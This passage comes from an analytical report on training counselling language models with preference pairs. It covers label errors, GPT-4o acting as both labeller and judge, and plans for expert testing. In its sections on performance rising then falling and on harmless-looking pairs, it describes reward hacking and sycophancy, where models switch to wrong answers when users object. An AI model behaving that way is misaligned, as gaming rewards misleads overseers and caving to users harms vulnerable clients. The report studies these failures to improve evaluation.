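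In the proposed last stage, experts grade replies without seeing the judge's scores. A judge passes if its agreement with the experts is statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another. A small sample makes this test easier to pass, because wide confidence intervals can hide a large shortfall. The developer should instead decide in advance how far below the experts' agreement a judge may fall, and have experts grade enough replies to detect a larger gap.

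## Training on the pairs and testing the trained model

Consistent labelling errors harm training more than random ones do. PsyCoPref's training results suggest that many of its labelling errors are consistent.

### What wrong labels do in training

Suppose experts prefer reply A to reply B with probability p, and each label flips at random with probability e. The data then label A "chosen" in two cases: experts prefer A and the label is right, or they prefer B and the label has flipped. The combined probability is:

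p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

*ROPO* (2024) proves that the best model DPO can find learns this distorted probability instead of p. The two therapists who checked PsyCoPref rejected an average of 11.5% of the labels. If these were all random errors, e would be 0.115, and a true preference of 0.90 would look like 0.81. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards would shrink from 2.2 to 1.4.

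Random errors make small differences harder to detect, but they don't change which reply is preferred more often as long as the error rate e is below one half. With e at 0.115, a preference's measured distance from one half shrinks to 77% of its true size, so a developer comparing two replies of nearly equal quality needs about 1.7 times as many pairs (1/0.77²) to estimate that distance as precisely.

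Systematic errors can reverse the order of preference. Suppose experts prefer the longer of two replies 40% of the time. With 11.5% random errors, the longer reply would be labelled "chosen" 42% of the time. If the same number of errors all favoured the longer reply, it would be labelled "chosen" 51.5% of the time, and a model trained on these pairs would learn to prefer longer replies. Collecting more pairs with the same errors would reinforce that preference.

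Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much random label errors harm the trained model. They flipped some of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. A reward model then compared its replies with those of a model trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean the flipped labels did no harm. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

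Reward models seem to tolerate random errors better. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random label noise scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, close to its score without noise. But fewer than 25% of the labels were actually wrong, because the noise seems to have replaced labels with random ones, some of which were right by chance. Systematically shifting the ratings also did little harm.

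Luo and colleagues also simulated flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the preferences DPO learned and the true ones was about 34 degrees, compared with 22 degrees for random flips. A standard correction that uses the overall flip rate did not change the angle. Their own method, which gives less weight to labels that the partly trained model contradicts, prevented the loss from random flips in the language model, but in the simulation it only reduced the angle from 34 degrees to 32. A method that relies on the dominant pattern in the data is unlikely to find errors that are part of that pattern.

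*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that errors in real preference data are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, that reward models tend to memorise these errors, and that later training amplifies them.

### What PsyCoPref's reward models learned

Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models on PsyCoPref, starting from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The trained models matched GPT-4o's labels on 98.1% and 97.8% of the test pairs. Of three existing reward models, the best matched 87.3% and the worst 57.9%.

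These figures are evidence against random errors. A reward model can't predict random errors, so if 11.5% of the labels were random errors, even a model that had learned the therapists' preferences perfectly would match only 88.5% of the labels. The 8B reward model differed from GPT-4o on only 2.2% of the test labels. If therapists rejected 11.5% of those labels, the model would have reproduced at least four fifths of the rejected ones.

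The true share may be lower. The test pairs contain only the best and worst replies to each message, so therapists might reject fewer than 11.5% of their labels. Some rejections also reflect one therapist's taste or a slip. But repeating the calculation with only the 5% of labels that both therapists rejected still gives more than half. The 98% therefore measures how well the reward models imitate GPT-4o, including some of its probable mistakes.

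PsyCoPref is also too narrow to use alone. When Zhang and colleagues trained an 8B reward model on 10,000 PsyCoPref pairs, it scored 96.3% on the PsyCoPref test but only 74.5% on RewardBench. With 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a general dataset, the scores were 85.5% and 88.8%. With 5,000 pairs from each, they were 95.8% and 89.6%. The counselling data can improve general judgment too. On a question about performing an appendectomy on a spouse at home, a reward model trained only on general data often gave higher scores to dangerous advice, while one also trained on PsyCoPref gave a higher score to a refusal.

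### Beating GPT-4o in GPT-4o's opinion

Zhang and colleagues then used two methods to train two Llama models to write replies. The first was ordinary DPO on the PsyCoPref pairs. In each round of the second, the model wrote eight replies to each of 6,400 client messages, the reward model ranked the eight replies to each message, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO.

GPT-4o compared the Llama models' replies with its own, using the same seven principles. In one condition the Llama models' replies could be any length, and in the other they had to match the length of GPT-4o's reply. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the Llama model's reply.

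| Model | Free length | Matched length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, before training | 28.5% | 15.0% |
| After DPO on PsyCoPref | 58.5% | 37.0% |
| After DPO in rounds | 69.4% | 46.4% |
| Llama 8B, before training | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| After DPO on PsyCoPref | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| After DPO in rounds | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Matching the lengths lowered every figure. The 8B model trained with ordinary DPO went from a clear win to a tie, so its advantage probably depended heavily on longer replies. The best model lost 10 points, about as much as the untrained 8B model. Since the untrained model had learned nothing from PsyCoPref, part of the drop may come from the difficulty of writing to a set length. Most of the best model's lead over GPT-4o was not due to length.

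The larger problem is that GPT-4o wrote the labels, was the opponent and judged the results. Its labels trained the reward models that picked the pairs in every round, so training moved the Llama models towards replies that GPT-4o rates highly. That would inflate their win rates. Judge models also tend to favour their own replies, which would lower the Llama models' win rates against GPT-4o. The 87% combines both biases with any real improvement, and is not enough on its own to separate them.

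GPT-4o preferred the best model's reply on 90.8% of the messages about crisis and safety, but this does not show that those replies were safe. The percentages published for this topic are consistent with a total of 65 messages, so 90.8% would be 59 wins, with a 95% interval of about 81–96%.

### What the therapists found

The two therapists provide the evidence that depends least on GPT-4o's judgments. They compared the best trained model's replies with GPT-4o's on 200 messages, half in each length condition, with the order shuffled so that position did not reveal which model wrote each reply. They clearly preferred the trained model overall in both conditions and on nearly every principle. The trained model did worse only on clarity when length was unrestricted, where its replies were longer.

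As explained earlier, the therapists' 82.5% agreement with GPT-4o on these comparisons is not far above chance. Their own preference is stronger evidence that the model outperformed GPT-4o on single replies, but only two therapists took part, and they had also checked the training labels.

Zhang and colleagues also had experts score 100 of the trained model's replies. The average scores were above 4 out of 5 on every principle, except for clarity in the matched-length condition. This exception is odd because, in the direct comparisons, clarity was weaker when length was not matched.

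High averages can hide rare failures. If 95 replies get a 5 for avoiding harm and five get a 1, the average is still 4.8. The content of the replies matters too. In one of the paper's examples, a client writes that they recently became paranoid, feared that relatives would kill them and panicked over a water fountain they thought was poisoned. Zhang and colleagues prefer the trained model's reply to GPT-4o's for its empathy and its questions about triggers. Neither reply suggests a medical assessment, and some clinicians would consider that omission more important than the difference in warmth.

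### Why performance rose and then fell

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tracked the models' win rates through one pass over the training data. With the fixed PsyCoPref pairs, both models' win rates rose and then fell. Performance was more stable when the pairs consisted of replies that the model being trained had generated and the reward model had ranked. With these pairs, the 3B model did better throughout than it had with fixed pairs, and the 8B model roughly matched its best fixed-pair performance.

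Zhang and colleagues interpret the rise and fall as reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its measured reward without improving its replies. They cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, in which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data and then got worse.

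Rafailov and colleagues fitted this pattern with a formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here R is quality, measured by GPT-4's win rates, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. As d increases, quality rises, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the peak.

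A likely cause is that fixed pairs specify only which of two existing replies should become more probable, not what should happen to all the other replies the model could write. As training continues, the model can drift towards replies unlike any in the data. Pairs made from its current replies correct it where it has drifted.

In PsyCoPref's case, the fall shows that the model had stopped improving even by the standards of GPT-4o, which was also the judge. It isn't evidence that the model had learned to exploit GPT-4o's biases, because a model that did so would have kept winning. The stable results with the model's own replies don't rule out exploitation, because the reward model that ranked those replies had learned from GPT-4o's labels. To test for exploitation, an outside judge or experts would have to compare replies from several points in training.

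The usual training statistics are a poor substitute for testing the model's replies. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no connection between how accurately a DPO model ranked pairs and how good its replies were. Penalising length did not prevent the decline in reply quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) later found that, under weak regularisation, all but one of the earlier remedies it tested failed, though its own method avoided the problem. Developers should therefore save the model at several points in training and choose among the saved versions by testing their replies.

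### Empathy and safety

The choice of objective also matters. Beikzadeh and colleagues took 2,379 requests for help from mental health forums on Reddit and had Mistral 7B write five replies to each. GPT-5, playing 50 patients per request, ranked the replies separately for empathy and for safety. The best and worst replies on each criterion formed a pair. Because one model wrote all the replies, differences in style between models could not affect these pairs.

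The team then trained Mistral 7B in several ways. One version used DPO on the empathy pairs alone. Another used MODPO, a form of DPO that takes a second objective into account through a reward model. With equal weights for empathy and safety, MODPO's predicted probability for an empathy label is:

σ(2Δ − m)

Δ is the reward difference that ordinary DPO would calculate, and m is the safety reward of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training, Δ is zero and the update's strength is proportional to σ(m). σ(m) is 0.50 if both replies are equally safe, 0.05 if the more empathetic reply scores three points lower on safety, and 0.95 if it scores three points higher. The model therefore learns empathy mainly from replies that are also safe. An unsafe "chosen" reply still pushes the model slightly in the wrong direction, so a safety veto remains useful.

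GPT-5, playing the role of 50 other patients, compared seven models in pairs on 600 test questions. The table shows the average win rates of the five trained models.

| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO on empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| One combined loss for both | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Separate models, merged afterwards | 52.5% | 58.4% |
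| Imitation of the most empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

Adding safety to the training lowered the empathy score by 16 points and raised the safety score by about 15. These scores are win rates against the other models, so 47.8% does not mean that fewer than half of the replies were safe. Three of the six opponents had also had safety training. The empathy-only model still ranked above the untrained Mistral model on safety, so by this measure it missed a possible gain in safety but did not become less safe.

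The evidence for the trade-off comes entirely from GPT-5, which both ranked the training replies and judged the test. The six clinicians compared the untrained model with a later version trained on five therapeutic criteria plus safety, but did not compare the two models in the trade-off. They preferred the later version on every criterion, though by a smaller margin on safety. In GPT-5's comparisons, the later version had a safety win rate of 52.3%, against 46.8% for the untrained model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Adding more objectives seems to have weakened the safety training.

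A study using questions with verifiable answers makes the trade-off more credible. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to imitate warmer versions of ordinary replies. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Training three of the models on cold, concise replies did not consistently raise errors, so warmth probably caused the increase. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. The study used imitation instead of preference pairs, but an overly warm counselling model could fail in the same way when a sad client believes something false.

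### Sycophancy from harmless-looking pairs

Training on pairs can also produce a behaviour that appears in none of them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer a question correctly and then switch to a wrong answer when the user objects. The open model OLMo-3-7B did this 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

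Almost none of the preference pairs resembled this situation. Only 4% involved multi-turn conversations, and only 11 pairs included a factual correction by the user. Chosen replies endorsed the user's view slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%).

The cause was the choice of models that wrote the replies. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected replies, so it moved the trained model towards the larger model's general behaviour, including its tendency to give in. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when Blank and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels.

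Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious preference pairs did not help, because the signal was spread so thinly over the whole dataset that an expert checking the pairs one by one would have found nothing wrong.

PsyCoPref is probably less exposed to this risk, because its replies come from 20 models and GPT-4o picked the winners. In Blank and colleagues' tests, pairs that a GPT model had selected from a varied pool produced less than half of the increase. But the risk remains if the models that win most often are also the most sycophantic. A developer can check this before training by measuring each model's sycophancy rate, then comparing the average rate across the chosen replies with the average across the rejected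 ones. If the average is much higher for the chosen replies, the pool needs changing.

Blank and colleagues tested only factual multiple-choice questions and trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Therapy may differ because a therapist often has good reason to accept a client's view, though doing so is dangerous when a client insists that they no longer need their lithium.

### A plan for testing the trained model

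The judge in the final test should come from a different model family than the labelling judge, the opponent and the trained model. Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in simulated patient encounters as well as in single answers, and recommend panels of judges from several families. The test should also include the labelling judge for comparison. If GPT-4o gives a model 87% and unrelated judges give it 65%, much of the model's apparent success may come from fitting GPT-4o's preferences. The opponents should include the untrained model and a current strong model, because GPT-4o is now easy to beat.

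Every comparison needs a version in which the replies are matched for length, and the developer should check that their lengths are in fact similar. If a model wins only when its replies are longer, experts have to decide whether the extra text would benefit clients.

Experts who did not help label the data should then compare replies without knowing which model wrote them. They should focus on the models the developer is choosing between, such as the empathy-only model and the one trained on both objectives. With 200 comparisons, a win rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 53–67%, which is enough to show that one model is better but too wide to show precisely by how much. The experts should also mark any reply they would not send to the client.

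Crisis messages need a separate test that counts unsafe replies instead of wins. The 65 crisis messages in PsyCoPref's test set are too few for this, because even if experts found every reply safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 4.5%. The test should include messages from clients who only hint at danger. It should also include harmless messages that mention death or self-harm, to detect a model that answers every difficult subject with a crisis number.

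PsyCoPref contains only single messages and replies, a limit that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A reply that praises the client's courage may work once but become tiresome by the fifth turn. Testers should hold longer conversations in which the client withholds information, changes the subject or repeatedly presses the model to agree with a harmful plan. People should play some of the clients, because simulated clients explain themselves too readily.

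None of these tests shows whether clients get better. The most rigorous trial described in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) had 210 participants, and those who used the chatbot Therabot had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety and a lower risk of eating disorders. But only 16% of the chatbot interventions based on language models had been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy, and a review found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. A trial should therefore measure symptoms with established scales, record harm and dropouts, and follow people for longer than three months.

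Before such a trial, a developer can test the model as Zhang and colleagues intend it to be used, drafting replies for a therapist to review. The therapist would still be responsible for what the client reads, and the developer could record how often therapists reject or rewrite drafts, and why, as early evidence of how the model responds to real clients' messages.
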